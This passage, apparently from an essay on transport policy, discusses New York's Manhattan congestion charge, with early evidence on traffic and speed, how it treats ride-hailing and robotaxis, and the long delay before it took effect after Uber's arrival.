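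The evidence for the congestion charge is better. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at busy times. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which collects the money, reported that about 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) compared New York with other cities using Google Maps data. Its first version estimated that speeds in the zone rose by about 15 per cent in the early months. The comparison makes a general change in traffic an unlikely explanation, but a few months are too short to show whether businesses or residents will move.

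The charge does less to discourage empty ride-hailing cars, because their passengers pay $1.50 a trip however long the driver spent without a passenger beforehand. A per-mile charge on robotaxis would cover empty driving too. But if a city charged only robotaxis, some passengers would go back to driving themselves. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns against distorting people's choices in this way. New York's daily charge partly avoids the problem because it also applies to private cars.

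New York's experience also shows how long it can take to act after a service is deployed. Uber arrived in 2011 without an environmental review. State legislators approved the congestion charge in 2019, and officials then produced an environmental assessment of about 4,000 pages before the charge took effect. The governor suspended the plan weeks before it was due to start in June 2024 and later revived it at a lower price. The charge began more than 13 years after Uber arrived.
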